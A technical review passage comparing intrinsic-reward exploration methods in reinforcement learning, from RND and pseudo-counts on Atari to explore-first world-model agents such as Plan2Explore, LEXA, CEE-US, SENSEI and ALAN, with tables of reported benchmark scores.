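Such results are hard to compare across papers. In Private Eye, PPO without a bonus averaged 5,020 points in the study of 54 environments and 105 in the RND paper. The gap between these two scores is more than half the size of the gain from RND. The two experiments differed in their settings and length of training.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several bonuses separately to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. Rainbow estimates the return of each action and learns from a replay buffer. Their baseline explored by the ε-greedy method, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated return. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames, after which about one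 action in a hundred was random.

The bonuses were RND, ICM and two versions of pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen something like the current image. A pseudo-count needs a model that assigns each image a probability ρ. Training the model once more on the same image raises this to ρ′, and the estimated count is:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The bonus is 1/√N. If the probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, N and the bonus are both about 1. If it rises only to 0.0101, N is about 99 and the bonus is about 0.1.

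The full version of the study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), covers 60 Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points, far above the ε-greedy baseline. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts, and ICM was only slightly better than the baseline.

In the six other games that researchers classify as hard to explore, the training curves showed no visible advantage for the bonuses. In Gravitar, ε-greedy clearly beat them. Private Eye was an exception in the raw scores. After 50 million frames, ICM averaged 12,156 points there, while ε-greedy averaged 128. Each method had five runs, so a few lucky ones could explain this gap.

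The bonuses helped in a few of the 60 games and hurt about as much in others. After 50 million frames, a pseudo-count bonus had raised the average score in Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228, while RND had lowered it in Chopper Command from 6,438 to 2,087.

Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which could have made the agents explore too much in easier games. They retuned RND and one pseudo-count on five other games and got similar results. They also extended training to a billion frames in a smaller set of games. The extra training did not help in the hard games, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

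Rainbow may already do some of what a bonus does. Its replay buffer repeats transitions with large errors more often, so the agent can learn from a rare reward without collecting it many times. A comparison with the RND paper supports this. In Venture, PPO without a bonus scored 0 after almost 2 billion frames, while Rainbow with ε-greedy averaged 1,460 after 50 million. Researchers had classified these games as hard to explore because DQN, an older agent that Rainbow extends, did badly in them, but part of the difficulty was evidently in learning from rewards once the agent had found them.

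The benchmark is less conclusive about the complete RND method because Ali Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus formula, without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found important. They acknowledge this and say those techniques might also help the other bonuses.

### Adjusting the bonus during training

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, trace the mixed results to the fixed weight on the bonus. In easy games, the agent keeps exploring although it has already found plenty of task reward. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization or EIPO, requires that the bonus not reduce the task return. With J_E as the expected task return and J_mix as the expected return from the task reward and the bonus together, the problem is:

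maximise J_mix(π) subject to J_E(π) = the highest possible J_E

Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance. EIPO therefore trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. The first policy, which also receives the bonus, trains on:

(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

The weight α rises when the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other policy, and falls when it earns more. Suppose wandering along a corridor earns 5 in bonuses and no task reward, while going to the goal earns 3 in task reward and 1 in bonuses. With α at 0, wandering has the higher total, 5 to 4. Once α is above ⅓, going to the goal scores higher. If neither policy has found any task reward, the constraint has no effect and the agent is free to explore.

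Chen and colleagues built a small grid to test this situation. An agent that saw only the 5-by-5 area around it earned 1 point for each step it spent at a goal at the top. A corridor at the bottom contained red dots that changed position in every episode, so they stayed novel. Over five runs, the dots distracted the RND agent, which scored less than an agent with no bonus. The EIPO agent scored slightly more than the agent with no bonus, possibly because the latter failed to find the goal in some runs. α fell at first and rose after the EIPO agent found the goal.

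The researchers then compared the methods in 61 Atari games, estimating the probability that one method outscores another. RND outscored PPO without a bonus with probability 0.49, no better than chance, which agrees with the benchmark on Rainbow. EIPO outscored the same baseline with probability 0.65. This measure doesn't account for the size of each win, so it shows that EIPO helps more consistently than RND but not how much it helps.

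In the games where RND had beaten plain PPO, EIPO averaged 436 on a scale relative to PPO, and RND with normalised task rewards averaged 427. The uncertainty ranges were very wide, from about 100 to 870, so EIPO's constraint on the task return had no clear effect on scores in these games. An earlier method, which keeps the two policies similar but doesn't constrain the task return, scored only 1.5 on this scale.

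RND did not match EIPO even with a better fixed weight. Chen and colleagues tried several weights in a selection of games, and a weight that helped in one game hurt performance in another. The right balance also changed during training. In most games α rose over time, as it would if the agent gradually needed less exploration. In Carnival, it fell late in training, and the score jumped at the same time.

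Unlike potential-based bonuses, EIPO does not guarantee that the best policy for the task stays the best. It compares its policy with another learned policy, which may be far from the best possible. Its estimates also assume that the two policies behave similarly, because only one of them collects data at a time. The gains were less consistent with ICM than with RND, so the method's settings may need adjusting for each type of bonus.

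### When a bonus still helps

Recent experiments look more closely at what agents learn from the task reward alone. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained PPO agents with six network designs, five of which had some form of memory. In one task, MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can succeed by remembering where it stepped off.

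The researchers used a bonus called E3B, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode, and varied the agent's other rewards. The table shows success rates, averaged over ten runs, for two of the memory designs, GRU (an older recurrent network) and RetNet (a newer design related to the transformer).

| Task reward | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B |
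|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal only | 14% | 18% | 16% | 56% |
| Small penalty for each step off the path | 0% | 17% | 0% | 55% |
| Points for progress along the path | 31% | 18% | 75% | 61% |
| Points for returning to known tiles | 3% | 18% | 7% | 55% |

When the agent received points for progress along the path, the bonus lowered the success rate of both designs. The bonus helped a great deal when the agent received equally frequent points for returning to known tiles, which did not help it learn anything useful. The frequency of a task reward is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent needs a bonus, which depends on whether the reward helps the agent learn what it has to learn.

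The penalty had the largest effect. The best policy stayed the same, since an agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty. But learning the path requires mistakes, and the agents learned to avoid the penalty by staying on tiles they knew to be safe. Both E3B and a second bonus, NovelD, got them moving again. NovelD's bonus per step was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so a bonus did not have to be larger than the penalty to work.

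The bonus did little for GRU with the basic goal reward, and an agent with no memory did worse with it, falling from 6% to nearly 0%. Visiting more of the grid is useful only to an agent that can remember the path. In an easier memory task, where the agent had to find and remember a single object, E3B raised GRU's success rate from 50% (chance) to 92%. In a third task, the agent saw a fixed sequence of symbols whatever it did, and no bonus made a substantial difference.

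These results may not carry over directly to Dreamer agents. In MysteryPath, the agent receives the basic task reward only for reaching the goal, and this reward does little to train its memory of the path. A world model trains its memory to predict the next observation, which in this task includes predicting whether a step will send the agent back to the start. The memory could therefore learn to track the path before the agent ever reaches the goal.

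Researchers have also continued to improve the bonuses. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent rewarded for learning progress began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while one using RND needed 50 million. The comparison doesn't show how far either agent eventually gets.

An agent can score highly in this game without exploring much. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a bug in a room with a rolling skull. If the player touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so an agent can keep fetching it and scoring indefinitely without leaving the level. The researchers had to add a rule that discards any attempt that scores this way.

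Another approach is to use intrinsic rewards for learning skills and leave the choice of when to use them to the task reward. Wayfarer, an agent that Lintunen and Machado (2026) present in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, works like this. One of its networks learns features that change slowly as the agent plays. For example, a feature might keep nearly the same value throughout one room and change when the agent enters another. For each feature u, a second network learns two skills, one for raising the feature and one for lowering it. The intrinsic reward for the first is the change over n steps:

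r = u(xₜ₊ₙ) − u(xₜ)

The second skill receives the same reward with the sign reversed. A main network, trained only on the game score, then chooses at each decision between a single action and a skill that runs for several steps.

Some features, such as a countdown timer, could change slowly without the agent's involvement, and a skill would then earn reward for doing nothing. To prevent this, Lintunen and Machado also train the feature network to infer the agent's actions, as ICM does, so that it tends to represent things the agent controls.

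Wayfarer builds on the components of Rainbow, the agent for which ordinary bonuses had seemed mostly redundant. It set a new record on a group of ten difficult Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play, with the largest gains in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Intrinsic rewards can therefore still help a strong learning method in hard games. Better exploration explains only part of the gains, because long skills also make it easier to work out which decision led to a reward. Wayfarer tended to choose skills at the edge of the territory it had explored and single actions in places it already knew.

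## Experiments that explore first and learn the task afterwards

The curious agents in Montezuma's Revenge picked up keys and opened doors while these were new, then stopped because the reward had faded. This is not a problem for an agent that explores first and learns the task afterwards. If its exploration policy abandons a useful behaviour, the replay buffer still contains a record of it, and a separate task policy can learn from that record. Plan2Explore introduced this two-phase design to Dreamer agents, and Keller and colleagues use it to compare 24 intrinsic rewards.

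After exploring without a task reward, the agent labels its stored experience with the task's reward function and trains a new task policy in imagination.

### What "zero-shot" leaves out

A "zero-shot" agent gets no new contact with the environment before its test, but it does get information about the task, in the form of a reward for every step it has stored. In Plan2Explore's main test, these rewards covered 3.5 million steps of simulated time, or 1.75 million decisions, because each action lasted two steps. An ordinary Dreamer agent training on the task for the same time receives just as many rewards, but it can use them to decide where to go next. Plan2Explore receives them too late to change what data it collects.

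Labelling stored data takes almost no effort in a simulator, which can calculate a robot's speed at any moment. If a physical robot has stored only camera images, a person or another program would have to judge how well each image fits the task.

### Plan2Explore on 20 control tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks with simulated bodies such as a pendulum, a hopping leg and a four-legged robot. The agents received only 64 by 64 pixel images as input. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each step gave a reward of at most 1, so the maximum score was 1,000.

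The table gives zero-shot scores after 3.5 million steps of exploration. The curiosity agent explored with a prediction-error reward, and the random agent chose its actions at random. Both then learned the task in the same way as Plan2Explore. Dreamer received the task reward from the start.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
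| Pendulum Swingup | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopper Hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Cheetah Run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Cartpole Balance | 951 | 917 | 963 | 970 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Walker Walk | 911 | 889 | 766 | 966 |
| Walker Stand | 331 | 459 | 302 | 656 |
| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Reacher Hard | 67 | 124 | 4 | 438 |

According to Sekar and colleagues, Plan2Explore "almost matches" Dreamer. On average it reached 81% of Dreamer's score, but results varied widely between tasks. It reached at least 90% of Dreamer's score in nine of the 20 tasks, and scored higher than Dreamer in Hopper Hop and Finger Spin. It reached only 20% in Quadruped Walk and 15% in Reacher Hard.

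Random exploration beat Plan2Explore in four tasks, including Finger Turn Hard, where a simulated finger has to turn a hinged object until its tip reaches a target. In that task, random exploration also scored slightly higher than Dreamer. Random movements probably turn the object often enough to provide the necessary data, so directed exploration adds little. In Cheetah Run, however, a task policy trained on random data scored close to zero.

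Plan2Explore's advantage over curiosity is also uneven across tasks. It scored higher in 12 and lower in eight, and Pendulum Swingup alone accounts for half of the difference between the two averages. Sekar and colleagues ran each experiment with only three random seeds, so small differences in single tasks mean little.

Poor exploration can't explain all of the low scores. In this simulator, the reward for walking is the reward for standing multiplied by a factor of at most 1, so any policy that scores 911 at walking would score at least 911 at standing. Plan2Explore explores without regard to the task, and the data it collected were evidently good enough for walking. Its score of 331 for standing must therefore come mostly from the later training of the task policy. Dreamer also scores lower at standing than at walking.

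In the few-shot test, the agents explored for a million steps and then practised the task for 150,000 steps (150 episodes). Over eight tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 644, curiosity 538 and random exploration 155. Dreamer, which trained on the task reward for all 1.15 million steps, averaged 700. The version of Plan2Explore that plans only one step ahead averaged 259.

Plan2Explore looks closer to Dreamer here than in the zero-shot test, mainly because the few-shot test left out several of Plan2Explore's worst tasks. On the eight tasks in the few-shot test, the zero-shot averages were 637 for Plan2Explore and 702 for Dreamer. Few-shot practice did reduce the data needed. With 150 episodes of practice, Plan2Explore reached about the same average after 1.15 million steps as after 3.5 million steps of exploration alone.

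### The Cheetah transfer test

If the task is known in advance, these results give little reason to explore without its reward. There is more reason to do so when the same data has to serve several tasks. Sekar and colleagues tested this with the cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. They added running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward to the standard task of running forward. The reward for running backward rose with backward speed up to 10 metres per second, and the rewards for flipping rose with rotation speed up to 5 radians per second.

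One Dreamer agent collected data while learning to run forward, one of four tasks. The researchers then used only that agent's data and world model to train a new policy for each of the other three tasks, which included running backward. The agent did well at running forward, but the new policies did no better than random exploration. Plan2Explore, which had explored without rewards from any of the four tasks, did well at all of them.

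The likely reason is that once a Dreamer agent can run forward, nearly all of its new data comes from running forward. Its world model has therefore trained on few flips and hardly any sustained backward running, so a policy practising these in imagination trains on predictions that the data does not support. Relabelling the data with a new reward can't add the missing movements.

This is the strongest experimental argument for replacing the task reward during exploration. Replacing it lowers the score on a known task (at running forward, Plan2Explore scored 784 and Dreamer 889), but the agent can then learn further tasks without collecting new data for each. Jin and colleagues' theorem describes the same tradeoff, since exploring without a known reward takes more episodes, but the data can then be used for any reward.

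The test has two gaps. Sekar and colleagues compared Plan2Explore with an agent that had only the task reward, but not with one that also received a bonus. Such an agent might also have collected varied enough data. The cheetah also has nothing to interact with except the ground, so an agent that tries many ways of moving its body covers all four tasks. In a room full of objects, an agent could move in many ways without touching anything useful.

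### LEXA: goal images in place of reward functions

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) extended the design to tasks with objects and removed the need for a reward function. Its agent, LEXA, has an exploration policy that trains on disagreement, much like Plan2Explore's. A second policy, the achiever, receives the current latent state and an image of a goal, and learns to make the scene look like the image.

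The achiever trains in imagination on goals drawn from the agent's stored images, which need no labels. It also practises in the environment, where it collects half of the new episodes. At test time, a person shows it a new goal image, such as one of an open cabinet, and it acts without further training.

The achiever still needs a reward that measures how close it is to the goal. Mendonca and colleagues tried two:

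- The cosine reward measures how similar the current latent state is to the latent state of the goal image.
- The temporal reward comes from a network that estimates how many steps it would take to get from the current image to the goal. The network learns from pairs of states in imagined sequences, where the number of steps between them is known.

The difference matters when a robot arm fills much of the image. Moving the arm to its position in the goal image makes the two latent states much more similar, even if the cabinet stays shut, so an achiever trained with the cosine reward tends to match the arm and ignore the objects. Moving the arm has little effect on the temporal reward because it takes only a few steps, so that reward depends more on the objects.

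The researchers tested LEXA on 40 goal images in four simulated environments. In RoboKitchen, an arm can operate objects such as a light switch, a kettle and a cabinet, and in RoboBins it moves two blocks between bins. In the other two, a walker and a four-legged robot must reach particular poses. The table gives the share of goals reached, over three seeds. DDL, an earlier method, also learns a temporal distance but has no separate exploration policy.

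| Agent | RoboKitchen | RoboBins | Quadruped poses | Walker poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, temporal reward | 37.5% | 69.4% | 31.4% | 36.7% |
| LEXA, cosine reward | 6.0% | 45.8% | 56.1% | 73.1% |
| DDL | 0% | 35.4% | 22.5% | 40.0% |

Choosing the better reward for each environment gives an average of 59%, but using either reward in every environment gives only about 45%. A designer therefore still needs to know at least whether the tasks involve objects or only the robot's body.

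Agents needed good exploration data to learn the tasks, but the data alone were not enough. Without a separate exploration policy, LEXA did not discover the more interesting tasks in RoboBins. DIAYN and a method that imitates stored actions reached none of the goals in RoboKitchen, even with LEXA's exploration policy.

On two of Plan2Explore's weakest tasks, LEXA also scored far higher, with 957 points against 331 in Walker Stand and 937 against 66 in Reacher Hard. Mendonca and colleagues warn against treating this as a rigorous comparison, because they ran LEXA with one seed on these tasks and used early stopping. Still, both agents explore by disagreement, so the scores are consistent with much of Plan2Explore's shortfall arising after exploration.

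### CEE-US: curiosity about separate objects

*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) uses a world model that represents each object separately. Its agent, CEE-US, receives the position, orientation and velocity of every object instead of an image, so it has no learned latent states. The world model is an ensemble of five graph neural networks. Each network predicts an object's motion from the object's own state, the robot's state and action, and the influence of every other object. Because each network applies the same learned functions to all objects, what it learns from pushing one block also applies to the others.

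Like PlaNet, CEE-US plans each action instead of using a policy network. It plans 30 steps ahead, first to find disagreement and later to earn the task reward. In the task phase, it computes the reward directly from predicted object positions, so there is no need to label data or train a reward predictor.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm played with four blocks for 600,000 steps, or about six and a half hours of robot time. It began moving blocks regularly after about ten minutes and lifting them after about 40. Then it had to perform four kinds of task:

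| Task | CEE-US | Same method with ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, 4 blocks | 97% | 83% |
| Flipping, 4 blocks | 88% | 25% |
| Throwing, 4 blocks | 61% | 32% |
| Stacking, 2 blocks | 91% | not tested |
| Stacking, 3 blocks | 27% | not tested |
| Stacking, 4 blocks | 2% | 0% |

The robot still succeeded at pick and place 96% of the time with six blocks, although it had never played with more than four. Its stacking got much worse as the tower grew. This difference is partly due to the scoring, which counts each block separately in the other tasks but requires a complete tower in stacking. The short planning horizon probably contributes too. Sancaktar and colleagues note that it limits both what the agent discovers in play and what it can do afterwards.

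The robot also had more help in the task phase than the term "zero-shot" suggests. The stacking reward included a term for the distance between the gripper and the next block, which guided the robot to the right block at each stage. The researchers also adjusted the planner's settings for each task.

In a separate test of data quality alone, the researchers gave each agent's stored experience to the same offline learning method, which trains a policy on fixed data. For picking and placing one block, the success rate was 43% with data from CEE-US, 18% with data from the version with ordinary networks, and 7% with data from an ICM agent without planning. The object-based model therefore improved exploration as well as later planning.

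In another comparison, the researchers replaced the disagreement reward with an RND reward but kept the same world model and planner. The robot spent more time holding blocks in the air, because RND rewards every unfamiliar position even if the model can already predict what happens there. Despite the extra lifting, the robot was not significantly better at picking and placing or at stacking, and it was worse at flipping and throwing. The disagreement reward was more useful here because it fell once the model had learned how lifting works.

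### When disagreement leads away from objects

CEE-US needs someone to supply the list of objects. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) returned to images and found that agents rewarded only for disagreement often made little contact with objects. In Robodesk, a simulation of a robot arm at a desk with a drawer, buttons and blocks, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, which sometimes solved a task by accident, such as pushing a block off the table. An RND agent mostly moved the arm around the middle of the desk, where it hit the buttons.

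SENSEI adds a measure of what people are likely to find interesting. The language model GPT-4 looks at pairs of images from earlier exploration and picks the more interesting one. A network learns to give images scores that agree with these choices, and the world model learns to predict the scores so that they are available in imagination. The exploration reward is:

r = interest score + β × disagreement

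The weight β is small until the scene's interest score passes a threshold, and then it increases. The agent therefore first goes to an interesting place, such as the location of a key, and then tries uncertain actions there.

In Robodesk, SENSEI interacted with most objects more often than Plan2Explore did. Both parts of the reward were necessary. In a dungeon game where the agent has to open a chest with a key, an agent with only the interest score carried the key to the chest and stayed there without opening it, because standing at the chest earned a high score at every step and opening it ended the episode.

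The study also tested whether exploring first speeds up task learning. In two such dungeon tasks, the researchers gave DreamerV3 a world model from 500,000 steps of exploration and then trained it on the task reward. Over ten seeds, DreamerV3 learned both tasks faster with SENSEI's world model than from scratch, but it was not consistently faster with Plan2Explore's. These results weaken the general case for exploring by disagreement first. The cheetah test showed that broad data can transfer to new tasks, but the dungeon tasks depended on a few rare events, such as opening a chest, and SENSEI's data contained more of them.

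### Exploration on physical robots

The experiments described so far all ran in simulation, where the program resets the scene after every episode and nothing breaks. Simulation also produces data far faster than a physical robot does. In *ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023), a Franka robot arm explored two play kitchens, making only 100 to 150 attempts of 20 steps for each object. That is at most 3,000 steps per object, less than a thousandth of Plan2Explore's 3.5 million.

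Because the robot collects so little data, ALAN discourages it from exploring its own arm's movements. It masks the arm out of the camera image and rewards visible change in the rest. It also rewards disagreement among several predictions of that change. An object detector picks places to explore, so each attempt starts with the gripper near an object. The world model is the same RSSM that Dreamer uses.

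After exploring, the robot received photographs of goals. It searched its stored attempts for those that came closest to the goal, then used the world model to refine their actions. The table gives success rates over ten trials per goal. LEXA used the same world model and also started near the object.

| Goal | LEXA | Change reward only | ALAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | 20% | 70% | 100% |
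| Pick up the knife | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Open the fridge | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Open the top shelf | 0% | 90% | 80% |

The arm takes up a large part of the image, and LEXA kept collecting data to improve its predictions of the arm. It never picked up the knife during exploration. Rewarding visible change was enough for the shelf task, which needs little precision, but the knife task also required the disagreement reward. A difference of ten percentage points corresponds to a single trial, so the shelf results do not show which of the last two methods is better.

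ALAN still needed people to intervene for safety and to put the knife or the pan back when it fell where the robot couldn't recover it. Curiosity can make such falls more likely. An agent that has rarely dropped a knife can't predict well what happens when it does, so a reward based on disagreement can encourage it to drop the knife. In a simulator this wastes one episode, but on a physical robot it can damage the equipment or stop data collection until someone arrives. Sancaktar and colleagues give this risk as a reason to direct exploration towards meaningful behaviour, although they tested SENSEI only in simulation.

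In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected 30 hours of play with a physical robot arm, which could run unattended for up to eight hours. They decided against rewarding the robot for its world model's uncertainty because the reward could be unstable while the robot was moving, and the model would have needed frequent updates as new data arrived. The reward would also have drifted with each update, which makes a robot harder to monitor and keep safe.

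Their robot instead uses language to vary its behaviour. A vision-language model proposes a short task based on an image of the table, such as sliding a carrot towards a container, and a pretrained robot policy attempts it. Unusual wording makes that policy behave less predictably, so the researchers use it to produce more varied contact with objects.

When an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the vision-language model generates an instruction for the robot to bring it back, so most resets don't need a person. Limits on each joint prevent drastic movements, but they could cause problems for a robot rewarded for uncertainty. The robot would never collect data beyond the limits, so its predictions there would stay uncertain and the reward could keep drawing it towards the limits.

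Yin and colleagues found a result similar to the cheetah test, with human demonstrations in place of the single rewarded task. They trained one video world model on six hours of successful demonstrations and another on six hours of robot play, then measured how much the predicted images differed from real ones (lower is better). The two models scored almost the same on successful actions, at 0.084 and 0.082. On missed grasps, the play model scored 0.066 and the demonstration model 0.080. The demonstration model often predicted success when the real robot failed, because its training data contained few failures.

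Training a policy inside the world model learned from play raised its success rate on the physical robot by up to 65%. The researchers tested two tasks, with 20 trials for each version of the policy. A network trained on a few demonstrations provided the reward. As in Plan2Explore, the robot collected its data without the final task's reward and then learned that task inside the model.

Yin and colleagues also trained a world model on data from people operating the robot and playing freely with the objects. This model was the worst at predicting how well other policies would perform, so variety alone did not produce the gains. People may have moved the robot in ways that its own policies never would. Robot play, in contrast, repeated too many similar movements. The researchers suggest that future systems could prioritize uncertain or rare interactions, which would bring back part of the curiosity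 reward they had rejected.

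## Comparisons of intrinsic rewards inside one world-model agent

Few of the experiments in which agents explore first varied only the intrinsic reward. When Sancaktar and colleagues compared SENSEI with RND in Robodesk, for example, SENSEI trained its policy in a world model's imagination, while the RND agent had no world model and learned with PPO. The gap between their results therefore mixes the effects of the reward and the learning method. Earlier rankings of intrinsic rewards conflict partly because many of them have this problem. A fair ranking needs to test every reward with the same agent on the same tasks.

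### Eight rewards without a world model

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) to compare intrinsic rewards. They point out that a leading curiosity method had used PPO while APT had used SAC, and that small differences in code can change scores even between methods that share an algorithm. They therefore tested eight intrinsic rewards with the same learner, which had an actor, a critic and a replay buffer but no world model.

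The benchmark has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm called Jaco) and four tasks for each. An agent explores for up to 2 million steps without a task reward and then practises one task for 100,000 steps. A score of 100% means the agent does as well as the same learner after 2 million steps of training on the task itself.

The best methods reached 40 to 70%. When agents received joint positions and speeds, an agent that skipped exploration did about as well as most that explored. Exploration helped more when agents received camera images, but most methods scored 20 to 50% lower than with joint positions and speeds. Skill-discovery methods did worse overall than curiosity and entropy rewards.

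Exploring for longer often didn't help either. Laskin and colleagues plotted 18 curves of performance against exploration time, and performance stayed flat or fell in nine of them. In the four-legged walking task with body sensors, extending exploration from 100,000 to 2 million steps raised the score from 265 to 721 with disagreement but lowered it from 185 to 143 with ICM. Both ICM scores were below the 229 of an agent that had never explored.

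These agents trained both the actor and the critic on the intrinsic reward before switching them to the task. Longer exploration gave the agents more varied data, but it also adapted both networks more closely to the intrinsic reward, which was removed at the switch.

### The same tasks with a world model

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) repeated the image-based half of the benchmark with DreamerV2, testing seven intrinsic rewards and random actions. This time, performance rose with longer exploration for every family of rewards. A world model remains useful after the switch to the task because it learns the effects of actions, which don't change with the reward.

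The table shows how the average score over the twelve tasks rose with changes to the agent. All agents trained on each task for 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| No exploration, no world model | 17.7% |
| No exploration, DreamerV2 | 28.2% |
| Disagreement, no world model | 39.0% |
| Disagreement, DreamerV2 (Plan2Explore) | 76.6% |
| The same, reusing only the helpful networks | 83.1% |
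| The same, with planning added | 88.9% |
| The same, with LBS instead of disagreement | 93.6% |

LBS, or latent Bayesian surprise, rewards the distance between the world model's prior and posterior, which measures how much a new image changes the model's estimate of the random part of the latent state. Replacing disagreement with LBS added about 5 points. Adding the world model had added about 38. The choice of agent therefore mattered far more than the choice between these two rewards. (The reference scores behind the percentages differ slightly between agents with and without a world model, but not by enough to affect this.)

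"Reusing only the helpful networks" refers to a test of which networks to keep after the exploration phase. Keeping the world model helped most. Keeping the critic made results worse throughout, because it had learned to predict intrinsic returns, which differ from task returns in size and meaning. Starting the task policy from the exploration policy helped the four-legged robot a great deal and the walker slightly, but it worsened results for the arm.

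The arm earns a reward only when it reaches a small target area. From watching the agents, Rajeswar and colleagues believe that exploration policies tended to carry the arm far from its starting position, usually away from the target. A policy with random weights stayed nearer and found the target sooner. When they made the rewarded area smaller, the exploration policy did more harm. So a policy can explore well but do badly at the task, even when the world model trained on its data is useful. In the arm tasks, random actions and skill discovery also worked better than curiosity or entropy rewards.

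They also looked for a sign that exploration had missed what a task needs. For each task, they calculated how much intrinsic reward an expert's behaviour would earn from an agent that had finished exploring. A high value suggests that the agent's model still predicts the expert's behaviour badly. For LBS, tasks with higher values tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.60 over the twelve tasks, p = 0.04). For RND, the correlation was −0.03. The LBS result is only suggestive, because they tested four rewards and one of four tests can easily reach this level by chance.

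### Three ways of training the latent state

Keller and colleagues extended this work to 24 rewards: nine for curiosity, four for entropy and eleven for competence. They left out LBS, the best reward in the DreamerV2 study, so neither study covers all the leading candidates. They also varied how the world model learns its latent states, using three versions of Dreamer:

- DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation from the latent state.
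- R2-Dreamer has no such decoder. Its latent state has to match the encoder's embedding of the current observation.
- NE-Dreamer predicts the embedding of the next observation from the latent states and actions so far.

Without a decoder, an encoder could make matching trivial by producing the same embedding for every image. R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer prevent this with a loss that compares a predicted vector with the actual embedding over many examples:

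loss = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.0005 × Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the i-th number of the prediction and the j-th number of the embedding. The first sum is small when each predicted number rises and falls with its target. A constant embedding correlates with nothing, so it would leave this sum large. The second sum discourages different numbers from carrying the same information.

Reconstruction keeps visual detail whether or not the agent will need it, while the other two methods can drop some of it. The three versions also differ in their extra networks and in the weight of this part of the loss, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

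### Near-perfect control, half-solved Craftax

The first test used all 25 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, with body sensors and DreamerV3. After a million steps of exploration, agents had to perform each task without any task-directed interaction. Agents trained on several of the intrinsic rewards matched the agent that had trained on the task reward from the start. Disagreement, CIG (the version of disagreement that avoids double counting) and Never Give Up were among the best. The summary score averages only the middle half of the tasks, so an agent could score 100% and still fail some of the hardest tasks.

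Agents scored much lower in Craftax. They received images and explored for 5 million steps, and the best reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error, one of the simplest rewards, did especially well. Many entropy and competence rewards that had beaten random exploration in the control tasks did no better than it in Craftax.

Keller and colleagues also tested the walker from images, and the best agents came close to the performance of agents trained on the task, so images alone don't explain the difference. The walker's body follows the same physics whether it stands or runs, so data from varied movement covers most of what a world model has to learn. In Craftax, later achievements depend on earlier ones, so an agent that never made a pickaxe has no data from which its world model could learn what a pickaxe can do.

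These results look better than those of the zero-shot test in the DreamerV2 study, where performance was generally weak. The tests differ in that Rajeswar and colleagues used images, explored with disagreement only, and planned each action without a trained policy. Their planner tended to do worse than a trained policy after practice, so planning probably explains some of the gap.

The walker experiment also tested transfer. One agent trained on the reward for standing, and the researchers used its data and world model to learn walking and running. They did the same with agents that had explored on intrinsic rewards. The measure was:

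gain = 100 × (score after exploring − score after training to stand) / score of an agent trained on the task

The last score for running was about 553, so an improvement of 111 points is a 20% gain. Curiosity rewards had the highest gains. R2-Dreamer produced some of the strongest results with body sensors, and DreamerV3 worked particularly well with images when the rewards were for curiosity or entropy. Competence rewards did much worse with images. A positive gain shows that exploring prepared the agent for running better than practising standing did, which is a modest standard.

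Results in RoboKitchen, the simulated kitchen from the LEXA study, varied by task and reward. With an RND reward, the agent opened the microwave in every test, but it could not open the hinged cabinet with any of the rewards. Only Proto-RL led to any success with the bottom burner, with a 20% success rate. Proto-RL, an entropy reward, sorts stored experience into clusters and rewards distance from a varied sample of it. Keller and colleagues warn against ranking the rewards by these results, because some of the runs used different versions of the code.

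### What exploration saves and what it costs

In the few-shot tests, where agents kept only their world model and stored data, Never Give Up with DreamerV3 had the best result in Craftax. It scored 15.8 after 500,000 task steps, while an agent that started from scratch, without exploration, scored 5.9. The from-scratch agent needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.2 times as many.

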